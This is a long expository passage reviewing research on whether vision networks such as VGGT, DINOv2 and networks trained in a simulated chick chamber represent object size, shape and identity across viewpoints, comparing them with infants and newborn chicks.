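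The type of experience also differs. Kellman's infants needed to see an object turn continuously, but VGGT learns from sets of still images in no particular order. Its training data includes a great many scenes, some from collections that show single objects from many sides. Bonnen and colleagues list as an open question whether such models can learn from the amount of data an infant gets.

VGGT also did well with greebles and computer-generated shapes, which were probably not in its training data. This is the strongest reply to these doubts, because a model that had only memorised how chairs and cars look from different sides should have failed on those objects. What VGGT learned about comparing views applies to unfamiliar objects, whereas what Alcorn's classifiers learned did not carry over even to new examples of familiar categories.

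### Pictures that do not belong together

The VGGT result comes from a single group of researchers. Two studies by others bear on how to interpret it, although neither used MOCHI.

In *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers*, Han, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave VGGT a mix of pictures of one scene and unrelated pictures. The model's embeddings hardly distinguished the two kinds in the early layers. The difference grew through the network and was largest in the final layer, though nobody had trained VGGT to detect unrelated pictures. This agrees with the finding that the odd object becomes identifiable at some depth in the network. However, this task is easier, because a picture of a different place differs from the rest in far more ways than one untextured chair differs from another.

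VGGT did not use this information to keep the unrelated pictures out of its reconstruction, and they damaged the result. Discarding low-confidence points afterwards did not solve the problem, because the unrelated pictures had already distorted the estimates. The reconstructions improved when Han and colleagues used the final layer to identify those pictures, removed them and ran the model again.

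In *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026) found more extreme failures. VGGT, DUSt3R, MASt3R and a similar model, Fast3R, can all produce dense three-dimensional structure from unrelated scenes, copies of a single picture and even random noise, and can find apparent matches between such images. COLMAP, an older program, looks for matching points and rejects those that no arrangement of cameras could explain, so with bad input it often produces no reconstruction. Paul and colleagues also developed scores based on COLMAP. These agreed with people's judgements of whether a set of views was consistent much better than an existing score based on MASt3R did.

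These failures don't undermine VGGT's accuracy on MOCHI. The researchers' method only ranks three pairs, and the matching pair can rank first even if the model reconstructs some false structure for the other two. But the method always picks a pair, even if all three pictures show different objects. The experiment shows that VGGT's confidence can help identify which pictures match, but not whether the model could detect that two pictures show different objects without a third for comparison.

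Success on MOCHI may also not extend to other tasks with several viewpoints. Kong (2025) reports a mismatch between people and vision models in recognising places from new viewpoints. *SSMNBench* (2026) uses several views of people with objects to test models that answer in words. Leading models reached only 44.9 per cent, far behind people.

### Matching parts without describing the whole

To see how VGGT might solve the task, Bonnen and colleagues picked points on object A by hand and looked at which parts of the other picture the network drew on when it processed them. In the middle layers, a point on one part of a chair was linked to the same part of the chair in A′, while the links to B were scattered. These are selected examples, not a measurement over all trials, but they suggest the network compares objects part by part. That would fit VGGT's training, which includes finding the same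 point in different images.

An observer who compares parts in this way doesn't need a complete description of either object, and neither does the signal-comparing system that Cohen describes. VGGT produces depths and locations, which are distal properties, so it comes closer than DINOv2 to having usable variables. But the researchers based VGGT's answers on its confidence rather than on a comparison of the shapes it reconstructed, so the experiment doesn't establish that those variables produce the right answers.

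VGGT also has both pictures at once, whereas Wood's chicks and the infants in habituation studies had to recognise an object from memory. A closer comparison would require the model to store a description of A and then, without access to the picture of A, use that description to choose between A′ and B.

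## What models encode internally about size, shape and identity

Researchers study which properties of objects a network represents by recording its internal activity while it processes an image. VGGT's success at finding the odd object out doesn't show which properties it represents.

### Reading a network's activity and changing it

A behavioural test scores a network's output, while an internal test examines the layers that lead to it. Most internal tests use probes, which show that a layer contains some information but not that later layers use it. A flexible probe may even compute the information itself. For example, the pixels of a photograph contain information about an object's distance, and a powerful enough probe could extract it from them. Careful researchers therefore run the same probe on the network's input for comparison.

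To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to intervene, which means changing the network's activity and observing the effect. In the encoder that represents the 10 cm cube at 2 m as (1, 2), an experimenter could change the 1, which stands for size, to a 2 and then run the rest of the network. If the network uses that number as the cube's size, it should behave as though the cube were 20 cm wide. If nothing changes, the network doesn't use the information the probe detected. A general drop in performance is harder to interpret, because almost any large disturbance makes a network perform worse.

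### Training a probe on 11 views or on one

A probe's score also depends on the views used to train it. Suppose a network is given images of two mugs, A and B, from 12 directions spaced 30 degrees apart, and turns each image into an embedding of three numbers. From direction θ, mug A gives (cos θ, sin θ, 0.5) and mug B gives (−cos θ, −sin θ, −0.5). The third number depends only on the mug, while the other two also depend on the direction. A linear probe averages the training embeddings for each mug, then assigns a new embedding to the mug whose average is closer.

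If the probe trains on 11 of the 12 directions, the first two numbers almost cancel out in the averages, so its answer depends mainly on the third. It then identifies both mugs correctly from the remaining direction, whichever one that is. If it trains only on the view from 0 degrees, the averages are (1, 0, 0.5) and (−1, 0, −0.5), and its answer depends mainly on the first number. The probe is right when the mug is turned by up to 90 degrees either way and wrong when it is turned further. That is 6 of the 11 new directions, or 55 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing.

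Both tests use the same embeddings. Training the probe on 11 directions shows that the embeddings contain something about each mug that holds across views, but the probe needed many labelled views to find it. Training on one direction tests whether the probe can find it without so many. Wood's chicks had the harder task, since they learned from one range of views and were tested on 11 new ones. A network whose probe passes after training on 11 views has therefore not matched a chick, though it may still encode identity even if the probe fails after training on one.

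*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) made a similar comparison for viewing direction. The scenes contained a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moved, the renderer kept the centres of both spheres at the same two pixels, so viewing direction could not be inferred from their positions in the image. Ding trained linear probes on eight models, including DINOv2, CLIP, MAE and several image generators, using images from cameras on circular paths. For comparison, Ding gave another decoder only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows.

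Near the training cameras, this decoder was as accurate as the probes. Far from them, its average error rose to 63 degrees (guessing gives 90), while the probes' error stayed between 6 and 8 degrees for seven of the eight models. The networks therefore encode direction in a more regular form than the outlines and shadows do. However, the models may well have seen similar viewpoints in their own training, so perhaps only the probes were extrapolating.

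Ding then edited the internal activity of one of the generators, PixArt-α. As the camera circles the scene, the difference between the two spheres' embeddings traces a circle in one plane of this activity. If the plane controls the viewpoint, editing the activity in it should turn the viewpoint of the generated picture. The edits changed the objects but not the viewpoint, although the plane did carry information about direction to later layers. A probe can therefore read a variable accurately from activity that doesn't control that variable in the output.

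### Real size and size in the picture

Lu and Golomb (2025), in *Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines*, tested whether networks and people's brain activity encode an object's real-world size, its size in the picture and its distance. They used 200 photographs, each of a different kind of object. For every pair of photographs, they measured how differently a network layer responded to the two. They then tested whether these differences matched the differences in each quantity, controlling for the other two.

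In both a ResNet trained to classify photographs and a version of CLIP, the early layers reflected an object's distance and its size in the picture, while the late layers mainly reflected its real-world size. Lu and Golomb found a roughly similar order in EEG recordings (electrical activity measured at the scalp) from ten people. The recordings matched distance most closely about 87 milliseconds after a picture appeared, size in the picture at 138 milliseconds and real-world size at 206.

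This result could reflect size constancy developing from layer to layer, but object recognition alone is a simpler explanation that fits as well. Lu and Golomb measured real-world size by averaging people's ratings of how big each kind of thing is. A network that recognises a ferry, and represents ferries as similar to other large things, would therefore produce the same result without allowing for distance. Their control supports this explanation. They gave the names of the objects to Word2Vec, a language model that has never processed a picture, and its representations also reflected real-world size (a correlation of 0.19) but neither of the other two quantities. When they cut the objects out of their backgrounds, the vision networks lost most of the information about distance but kept real-world size in their late layers, as recognition alone would predict.

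Lu and Golomb think real-world size is partly a matter of meaning, although it explained some EEG activity that word meanings did not. Their measure of distance is another weakness, because they calculated it by dividing rated size by picture size, so the three quantities are not independent. A better test of size constancy would show networks the same unfamiliar object at several distances, or a real chair and a doll's-house chair that fill the same part of the picture.

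*Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (Jacob, Pramod and colleagues, 2021) tested classifiers for effects known from human and monkey vision. It expressed each effect as a comparison of distances between embeddings. Under Weber's law, for example, the embeddings of a 10 cm and an 11 cm line should be about as far apart as those of a 20 cm and a 22 cm line, because the ratio is the same. The table gives the results for an untrained VGG-16 network with random weights and for five classifiers trained on ImageNet.

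| Effect | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in length depend on the ratio (Weber's law) | No | Yes |
| Scaling two parts together changes the response less than scaling them in opposite directions | Yes | Yes |
| A change in solid shape counts for more than the same change in flat lines | No | No |
| A pattern and its surface bending or tilting together counts as a smaller change | No | No |
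| Partly hidden objects resemble the same objects side by side | No | No |
| Cutting an object at its natural joints changes it less than cutting it elsewhere | No | No |

Both effects in the trained classifiers concern proportions within a picture. When the cube with the disc on its face moves away, the images of the cube and disc shrink by the same factor, so a network that encodes their ratio can recognise the pattern at any distance, but the ratio doesn't indicate how big the cube is. This sensitivity to proportions comes partly from the architecture, since the untrained network had it too. In trained VGG-16 it was much weaker than in monkey neurons.

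### The shape in the picture and the shape of the object

These classifiers lack the effects that depend on the distal object. People quickly find a cuboid that points a different way from those around it, but are slow to find the same line difference when the drawings look flat. The classifiers' representations of the two cuboids were no further apart than those of the flat drawings. The pattern effect is the closest to shape constancy at a slant. Some monkey neurons respond similarly when a surface and its pattern tilt together, as the disc and cube do when someone tips the cube. The classifiers showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction.

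Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues at Bristol, working with the psychologist John Hummel, studied another aspect of shape, the relations between an object's parts, such as whether a mug's handle is on its side or across its top. People are especially sensitive to these relations, possibly because they help to tell categories apart. If so, a network should become sensitive to them by learning to classify. *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning*, by Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues, reports that the internal representations of networks trained to classify large sets of objects lacked this sensitivity. An earlier version, *The contrasting shape representations that support object recognition in humans and CNNs*, explains the difference in terms of proximal and distal features. On this account, the networks fit whatever in the image predicts the label, while people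 infer properties of the object itself.

The networks' results are good evidence that classification training isn't enough to produce sensitivity to relations. They are weaker evidence about why people have that sensitivity, since it might also come from a lifetime of handling objects and watching them move. Training networks to classify by shape instead of texture wouldn't settle the matter either. *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) proposed a separate measure of how well a network encodes the arrangement of a shape's parts, because the usual tests only compare the weight it gives to shape and to texture.

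Models that learn without labels contain more information about the distal object. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) trained probes to read depth and the direction each part of a surface faces. The probes recovered both well from DINOv2, and almost as well from the image generator Stable Diffusion. An observer needs the direction of a surface to tell a tilted disc from an ellipse. The models did worse when the probes compared two views of the same thing.

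These results are compatible, because a surface's direction relative to the camera changes whenever the camera moves. A network can describe the slant of every surface correctly in each picture without linking the descriptions from different pictures. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) uses a stricter test, requiring the probe to give the directions in one frame of reference shared by all the views. Later encoders trained on single images still have trouble across views. According to *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), the DINO family, including DINOv3, performed best at labelling parts of an image from unfamiliar camera angles, but every encoder got worse at those angles.

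### Which patches belong to one object

DINOv2, CLIP and MAE are *vision transformers*, networks with a separate embedding for each small patch of a picture. To represent an object as one thing, such a network has to mark somehow which patches go together, which psychologists call *binding*. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to decide from the embeddings of two patches whether the patches belonged to the same object.

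The probe was right 90.2 per cent of the time for DINOv2-Large. Always answering "different" would have been right 72.6 per cent of the time, so the probe removed about two-thirds of that baseline's errors. It scored 84.2 per cent with a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, 82.9 with CLIP and only 76.3 with MAE. These last three models share a basic architecture, so the training signal probably matters, although differences in training images could contribute. Yet MAE was among the models from which Ding could read viewing direction most accurately, so it evidently keeps a lot of information about the view but does little to group a picture into objects.

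Across its layers, DINOv2 seems to shift from binding, which keeps individual objects separate, to recognising categories. Li and colleagues tested it on a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers, the probe increasingly separated the individual cars, but in later layers it tended to group all the red cars as one object.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that much of the signal that two patches belong to the same object depends on how close they are. In one layer of DINOv3, for large objects, the probe gave two patches of the same object a 74 per cent chance of belonging together when they were less than three patches apart, and 50 per cent when they were more than 22 apart. Singal considers this decline unsurprising because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. The signal that remains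 at long range seems to follow the object's category. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, and simple similarity between patches explained less than half of that gap.

Li and colleagues also intervened on DINOv2 by shuffling values among patches in the part of its activity that the probe had identified as binding. A standard score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and the network did worse at its original training task. When they instead gave every patch of an object the average value for that object, the score rose to 37.0. The shuffling result is suggestive, but scrambling some other part of the activity might do similar damage. The improvement from averaging isn't decisive either, because the researchers chose which patches to average using the true outlines, which are what the score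 tests the network on recovering. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

All of this concerns patches within one picture. A network could bind all the patches of a mug together and still fail to recognise the same mug in another photograph.

### How multi-view models match two pictures

Multi-view models have to connect pictures, and researchers can now describe roughly how they do it. Suppose two photographs show the cube from different places. The position of a corner in one photograph fixes the line of sight on which the corner lies, but not how far along it. Seen from the other camera, that line of sight appears as a line across the picture, and the corner must be somewhere on it. Geometers call this relation *epipolar geometry*. A three-by-three matrix F, the fundamental matrix, expresses it for all points at once.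 If x₁ and x₂ are the positions of the same point in the two pictures, then

x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0.

In *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025), Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues trained small non-linear probes to read F from each layer of VGGT, DUSt3R and Depth Anything 3. In VGGT, the probes' error dropped suddenly around layers 12 to 14 of 24 and continued to fall. At about the same depth, the network's *attention*, which controls how much each patch draws on every other patch, began to link matching patches across the two pictures. After disabling selected attention links, the researchers concluded that this matching helps cause the geometric representation.

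VGGT learns to predict the two cameras' positions, directions and lenses, which mathematically determine F. So it's not surprising that VGGT contains F, even though training never corrected the models' estimates of it. The intervention is more informative because it connects the geometry to a particular process inside the network.

Other studies broadly agree about where this happens. *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* (2025) reports that VGGT's attention across pictures concentrates on a small number of patch pairs, much like a list of matching points. *RegimeVGGT* (2026) reports that the gain from probing was largest in layers 11 to 18, after subtracting what the probes could learn from simple image features. It also reports that restricting early layers to one picture at a time weakened the geometric information. Judging whether two pictures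 overlap comes later still. In *What VGGT Knows About Overlap* (2026), a learned selector ignored layers 0 to 12 for this task and gave the most weight to layer 17 when the pictures showed different places.

Stary and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding multi-view transformers*, examined a variant of DUSt3R layer by layer and found that it also uses the reconstructed geometry to refine its matches. The models use learned expectations too. When Bratulić and colleagues covered parts of the pictures, the models still inferred matches for the hidden areas. This makes them more robust than older programs that rely on visible points, but it may also help explain why, as Paul and colleagues reported, they find structure in unrelated pictures and random noise.

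These interventions show that matching supports the representation of geometry. None of them changed the encoded size or shape of an individual object, so they don't show that the models have usable variables for these properties.

### What happens to viewpoint

Networks that encode an object's category also retain information about viewpoint. DINOv2's late layers group objects by category, and CLIP learns from captions, yet Ding's probes could recover the viewing direction from both models to within a few degrees.

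There is less evidence of constancy for size than for shape or identity. The late layers studied by Lu and Golomb encode how big a kind of object usually is, which stays the same at different distances only because the object's kind stays the same. It is still unknown whether any of these networks encodes the size of a particular unfamiliar object as unchanged when it moves away.

Models differ in what they encode about shape. Classifiers mostly encode features of the two-dimensional image. DINOv2 also encodes depth and slant, but relative to the camera, so its representation of a shape depends on the viewpoint. VGGT is less tied to a single view because its point maps place points from several images in a shared coordinate frame. It also encodes the camera's position.

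How a model encodes the identity of individual objects depends most clearly on the training signal. *Self-supervised visual learning from interactions with objects* (2024) compares variants of SimCLR on pictures of the same chairs. SimCLR-TT, which learns to give similar embeddings to views close together in time, produced a tight cluster for each chair. AA-SimCLR, which also learns from the actions that lead from one view to the next, grouped the pictures more by viewpoint, placing two different chairs seen from the same side closer together than one chair seen from two very different sides.

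## Training models on the visual experience of newborn animals

Comparisons such as the one between SimCLR-TT and AA-SimCLR suggest that the training signal affects how a network groups views of an object, but those networks did not learn from what any particular animal has seen. Wood's chicks allow a closer comparison between animal and network because each chick saw one object in a bare chamber. Researchers can therefore reconstruct most of what a chick could have seen after hatching and train a network on that alone. They can then change the network's experience or training objective and measure which invariances change.

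### Rebuilding the chick's chamber

Wood's group at Indiana University used the video game engine Unity to build a virtual copy of the chamber, called a *digital twin*. It has the same proportions as the real chamber and shows the same objects on its two screens. A simulated agent with a camera on its head moves to a random spot while facing the object, turns its head 30 degrees each way about three axes, then picks another spot. The program saves ten small images a second. The researchers train a network on these images, starting from random weights, and then freeze its weights.

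To test the network, the researchers put the chicks' test objects on the virtual screens, collect new images, and train a linear probe on the network's embeddings to tell the two objects apart. The network's score is the probe's accuracy on ranges of views the probe was not trained on.

*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Pak and Wood, 2021) used an early version of the method, training networks on all 24 animations from the experiment, 12 for each object. Those networks had already seen every test view, so they could help predict the chicks' choices but couldn't show whether a chick's own experience was enough to learn from. In another study that year, Lee and colleagues gave each network 10,000 images of one object in one range of views. Networks trained with SimCLR and BYOL scored about as well as the chicks, even when the probe also learned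 from a single range of views. On that version of the test, a network trained on the millions of photographs in ImageNet beat the chicks by only 4.9 percentage points.

### A loss that links neighbouring frames

SimCLR and BYOL do not use the order in which an animal sees things. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood used temporal learning instead, and replaced the convolutional networks of the earlier studies with transformers. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, which builds in some knowledge of how images are organised. A transformer has to learn more of this from its data.

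Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss. For frame t, the loss is

L = −log { [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)] / Σ exp(sₖ/τ) }.

Here s₁ and s₂ are the similarities between the embedding of frame t and the embeddings of the next two frames. The sum in the denominator covers all the other frames the network is processing at the same time, including those two. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity, and Pandey and colleagues set it to 0.5. They chose a window of three frames, about 300 milliseconds at ten frames a second, because neurons keep firing for 100 to 400 milliseconds after an image appears.

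Suppose the network processes five frames. Frames 2 and 3 come right after frame 1, while frames 4 and 5 come from other moments. If the embedding of frame 1 has a similarity of 0.9 to each of the others, all four terms are equal, so the fraction is 2/4 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the similarities might be 0.9 and 0.8 for frames 2 and 3, and 0.5 and 0.1 for frames 4 and 5. Dividing by 0.5 and taking exponentials gives 6.05, 4.95, 2.72 and 1.22. The fraction is now 11.00/14.94, or 0.74, and the loss is 0.31. If training then lowered the similarity of frame 4 to 0, the loss would fall to 0.18. Training therefore pulls the embeddings of neighbouring frames together and pushes the others apart.

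The formula has no term for objects. In the chick's chamber, frames 4 and 5 will often show the same object as frame 1 from another position or angle, but the loss still pushes them away. The object turns only about 4 degrees between the first and third frames of a window, so the network never gets a direct signal that two very different views show one object. If it recognises the object from a new side, it must have linked the views through a chain of intermediate ones or found features that many views share.

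### Comparing the networks' scores with the chicks'

With a probe trained on 11 ranges of views, the transformers matched or outperformed the chicks, though the smallest, single-layer one did worse than the others. With a probe trained on one range, they did about as well as the chicks. Convolutional networks trained with the same loss scored 7.3 points higher than the transformers. VideoMAE, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of short video clips, also matched the chicks but scored 19.6 points lower than the convolutional networks.

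The chicks' and the probe's scores measure different things, so "on a par with chicks" means less than it seems to. A chick loses points whenever it wanders away from an object it recognises, but the probe can't wander. The probe also learns from 11,000 labelled images that include both objects, while the chicks get no labels.

The 2024 study by Pandey and colleagues shows how much this matters, because it also tested networks that had learned nothing. An untrained convolutional network with 34 layers scored 76.1 per cent, which is more than the chicks' 69 per cent on new views. A network can therefore beat the chicks' score on this test with random weights, thanks to its architecture and the labels given to the probe. The gain from training is better evidence of learning:

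| Network and training method | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 4 layers, temporal learning | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| Convolutional, 10 layers, SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Convolutional, 34 layers, SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The four-layer network is the most convincing case because it started close to chance, learned without artificially altered images, and improved by almost 25 points after seeing one object through a range of 60 degrees.

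Besides temporal learning, five methods that learned from single images also worked, scoring between 68.5 and 82.6 per cent with 18-layer networks. This suggests that networks can become tolerant to changes in viewpoint without linking frames in time. It could also mean that the views of a solid object lead quite different learners to similar features. But an untrained network with 10 layers scored 60.1 per cent and one with 34 layers scored 76.1, so the weaker methods may have added little to what the architecture already provided.

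Pandey and colleagues also tested whether the chicks and the models found the same views easy or hard, by correlating the chicks' average scores across the 12 ranges with each model's scores. All the temporal models except the single-layer transformer matched the chicks' average pattern at least as closely as a typical individual chick did. This comparison favors the networks, because each was tested on thousands of images, while each chick had only 14 trials per range, so chance lowers its correlation with the group. Pandey and colleagues report this result only for the temporal models, so it doesn't show that networks trained in other ways would match the chicks less well. Some views may also be hard for any observer because the two objects look alike from those sides.

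The researchers also tried a readout without labels, which is closer to the chicks' situation. They used an autoencoder's error to measure familiarity, as Ayzenberg and colleagues had done in their comparison with infants. They attached a decoder to each frozen temporal network and trained the decoder only on images of the familiar object. The unfamiliar object produced reliably larger errors for the convolutional network and for three of the four transformers, but the difference was small. For the convolutional network, the reported statistics imply a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so an image of the familiar object would have a smaller error than an image of the unfamiliar one only about 57 per cent of the time. Most of the accuracy in the main results therefore depends on the labelled probe.

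In a last comparison, the researchers replaced the chamber images with video from cameras worn by graduate students during their day. On the chicks' test, some models did better with this richer material, others did worse, and two showed no difference. For this task, training on views of one object from many positions was roughly as useful as training on varied scenes from around a campus.

### From colour to shape

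Chicks can also prioritise shape over colour, even after growing up with only one object. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) investigated how a network could come to do the same. Their 16 test objects combined four shapes with four colours. A network's *shape score* is the average cosine similarity between its embeddings of objects with the same shape, and its *colour score* is the same average for objects with the same colour.

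Untrained transformers grouped the objects by colour. The six-layer version had a shape score of 0.07 and a colour score of 0.90. After training by temporal learning on 80,000 frames of the students' video, its shape score was 0.71 and its colour score was 0.21. The three- and nine-layer versions changed in the same way, and all three also grouped by shape when the objects were more realistic.

Pandey and colleagues then trained new networks in a digital twin of a different chick experiment, in which the only object had two faces, each with its own shape and colour. The object rotated continuously, completing a turn every six seconds. They varied how the agent moved and whether the frames stayed in order. Each cell in the table gives the shape score, followed by the colour score.

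| Views used for training | Transformer, 3 layers | Transformer, 6 layers | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.18 / 0.78 |
| Free movement | 0.62 / 0.12 | 0.84 / 0.06 | 0.97 / 0.03 |
| No head movements | 0.55 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.96 / 0.03 |
| Jumps between places, no travel | 0.44 / 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.96 / 0.02 |
| Jumps nearer and farther only | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.03 |
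| Jumps left and right only | 0.86 / 0.06 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.97 / 0.03 |
| Free movement, frames shuffled | 0.18 / 0.85 | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.14 / 0.84 |

When the agent could move freely, the trained networks grouped the objects by shape. When the researchers restricted its movement, the six-layer transformer no longer grouped them strongly by either property. Pandey and colleagues conclude that shape perception depends on seeing many different views linked in time.

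The three-layer results fit this conclusion less well. That network still tended to group by shape under every restriction on movement, and it scored highest when the agent could only jump left and right. Each transformer score averages only three training runs, so the researchers trained ten more three-layer networks in that condition and ten with free movement. Four of the ten restricted networks learned to group by shape, compared with nine of the ten with free movement. More varied views made shape grouping more likely, but some networks learned it without them.

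Shuffling had the most consistent effect, and it affected the convolutional network too. It removes a useful cue, but it also makes the loss pull together three frames from random moments. That leaves no stable pattern to learn, so it's not surprising that most of the scores stayed close to those of untrained networks.

The researchers also used the students' video to train two kinds of network without temporal learning. An autoencoder learned partial sensitivity to shape, and GreedyInfoMax, which trains each part of the network separately, learned none. Both still grouped objects mainly by colour. However, these networks differ from the temporal models in more than their use of time. For example, an autoencoder is trained to reproduce the colours in its input, which encourages it to encode them. A cleaner control, which Pandey and colleagues did not report, would be ordinary SimCLR, which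 uses a similar loss but learns similar representations for two altered copies of a single frame.

The shape score is only loosely related to object constancy, because it comes from one picture of each object. A red triangle and a blue triangle can match just because their outlines match in those pictures. The score shows which features a network relies on to compare objects, but a network could score well even if it couldn't recognize the same shape after it turned.

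### Where the preference for shape came from

Timing alone can't explain why the networks relied more on shape than on colour. While one face of the object is in view, neither its shape nor its colour changes, so a network that learns by linking neighbouring frames could rely equally well on either. The researchers traced the difference to the *augmentations*, the random alterations made to each frame during training. All the results in the table come from networks trained with five of them: blurring, cropping, flipping, removing colour and shifting colours at random.

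When Pandey and colleagues trained transformers on the students' video without augmentations, the networks still grouped by colour. The six-layer version scored 0.05 for shape and 0.92 for colour with temporal learning alone, and about the same with blurring, cropping or flipping. With random colour shifts as the only augmentation, it scored 0.81 for shape and 0.13 for colour. Removing colour from some frames instead gave similar scores of 0.79 and 0.16.

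These results support the training-signal explanation more directly than the movement experiments do. The videos, architecture and loss were the same with and without augmentations, and the videos contained plenty of information about shape. Yet the network grouped objects by shape only when augmentations made colour unreliable during training. If a good model of objects had been enough to produce shape-based grouping, the networks trained without augmentations should have shown at least some of it.

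The single-layer transformer mostly failed to learn shape grouping, with scores of 0.26 and 0.66 after free movement in the chamber, and Pandey and colleagues conclude that a network needs to be large enough to learn it. But when random colour shifts were the only augmentation, the same network scored 0.84 for shape and 0.15 for colour on the students' video. Its small size therefore made it more sensitive to the training recipe but did not prevent it from grouping by shape.

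Animals do not randomly shift the colours of what they see, so the researchers looked for a natural substitute. The human retina has colour-sensitive cones packed into a small central area, surrounded mostly by rods, which are colour-blind. When the eyes move, the same part of a scene can go from colour to nearly grey. To imitate this, the researchers filtered the students' video so that only a central disc of each frame kept its colour. They used no other augmentations.

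The networks relied more on shape when the coloured disc was smaller. The nine-layer transformer's shape score was 0.79 when the whole image was grey, 0.71 with a disc of 7.5 pixels in radius, 0.42 with a radius of 15 pixels and 0.02 with a radius of 30 pixels. The 7.5-pixel radius is the closest match to a human eye in an image 320 pixels wide. A more realistic retina also blurred the edges of the image, magnified the centre and moved the disc towards motion. This retina helped the three-layer network with two of three sets of test objects. On the objects from the chick experiment, that network's shape and colour scores were both 0.44.

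The simulated retina is a plausible way for evolution to influence what an animal learns without giving it any knowledge of shapes. The result is less surprising, though, because a filter that removes most of the colour from training has much the same effect as the greyscale augmentation. The evidence doesn't yet extend to chicks, since the researchers modelled the filters on human eyes and trained those networks on human video.

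### Built-in structure and learning

The convolutional networks show how built-in knowledge and learning from experience can substitute for each other, whereas most versions of the debate over innate constancy contrast the two. The networks' filters build in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the image, though they contain no description of any object. The table shows that the convolutional network learned to group by shape under every restriction on the agent's movement. With the assumption built in, it needed less varied experience than the transformers.

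The 2024 study's viewpoint test showed the same pattern. Untrained convolutional networks did better the more layers they had, and the ones that started out worst gained the most from training.

Animals may get some of this structure before birth or hatching. Pandey and colleagues suggest that waves of spontaneous activity in the retina could train a general-purpose learner into something like a convolutional network before the eyes receive any light. The structure would then be present at birth but partly learned. The researchers did not simulate this stage, so the proposal remains a guess about chicks. But it shows that a constancy found in a newborn, such as the one Slater found with cubes, need not come from inherited knowledge of objects.

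Wood had concluded from the original chick experiment that newborn brains come equipped for invariant object recognition. He and his colleagues now think that the simulations make this assumption unnecessary, and that chicks start with a general ability to learn from sequences. The simulations weaken the original argument, which assumed that a week with one object is too little to learn from. They give less support to the new explanation, because networks that ignored the order of the images passed the same test. The evidence that chicks use timing comes from experiments on chicks, which recognised objects poorly after growing up with ones that moved too fast or not smoothly.

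### Passive viewing and sample counts

The simulated agent followed a fixed routine designed to cover the whole chamber, whereas a chick chooses where to go and may spend hours in one corner. The networks therefore learned from views that were available to a chick but may have been more varied than what any chick actually saw. The images also never included the agent's own body, but a chick can see its wings and feet.

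In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) let artificial agents control their own movement in the virtual chamber. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats whatever earns reward, and their reward came from an internal drive rather than from the experimenters. Some developed a preference for an object, much as chicks do when they imprint. Almost all the chicks could recognise their object from new viewpoints, but the agents' recognition tended to depend on the view. The chicks also behaved more alike than the agents did.

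This is the main result against the claim that a generic learner in the chick's world will develop the chick's abilities. The agents differed from the temporal models in two ways, and it is difficult to say which mattered. They chose their own views, which may have been less varied, and they learned from a different signal. Giving an active agent the temporal loss, or training a passive network on the views that the agents chose, would help separate the two.

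The amount of training is also hard to compare. If an animal's visual system learns from one image every 100 milliseconds, which is a rough estimate, a chick that sleeps half the time takes in about 430,000 images in its first day and 3 million in its first week. The networks' 80,000 images would then equal about four hours of a chick's life. But the networks went through those images 100 times, which makes 8 million presentations, more than a chick gets in a week. Whether the networks learned from more or less experience than the chicks therefore depends on whether one counts images or presentations.

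### Video from children's head cameras

Researchers can't control what a baby sees, but they can record some of it. The best-known recordings, SAYCam, were made with cameras worn by three children from about 6 to 32 months old. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) traces work with such recordings back to a 2020 study, in which networks learned to represent object categories from a child's video by temporal classification, which means identifying the stretch of video a frame came from. In 2024, a model called CVCL learned to connect words with objects from 61 hours of one child's video and the accompanying speech.

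Later studies have used more children and more data. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) trained separate models for each of the three children, with seven times as much transcribed speech, to check whether the earlier findings depended on one child. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) used BabyView, a newer collection of 863 hours of infant video, to train models of two designs, because it was still unclear how robust and general such learning is.

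*Objects Before Words* (2026) built a preference for objects into a model like CVCL. A separate program picked out possible objects in each frame and tracked them for a short time around each spoken phrase, and the model learned to match the speech to those tracks. This raised accuracy by 2.6 points over CVCL on a test with images from the child's own video. The gain suggests that having objects picked out for it helps a learner slightly. It is weak evidence about whether infants start with such a preference, since a preference that helps a network only slightly could still be innate in children.

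These models also had help that no child has. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) started with 478 hours of SAYCam and kept 138 hours for training. The researchers selected these hours by using X-CLIP, an existing video-language model, to discard clips in which the speech did not match the picture well enough. The selection therefore relied on what X-CLIP had learned from other data.

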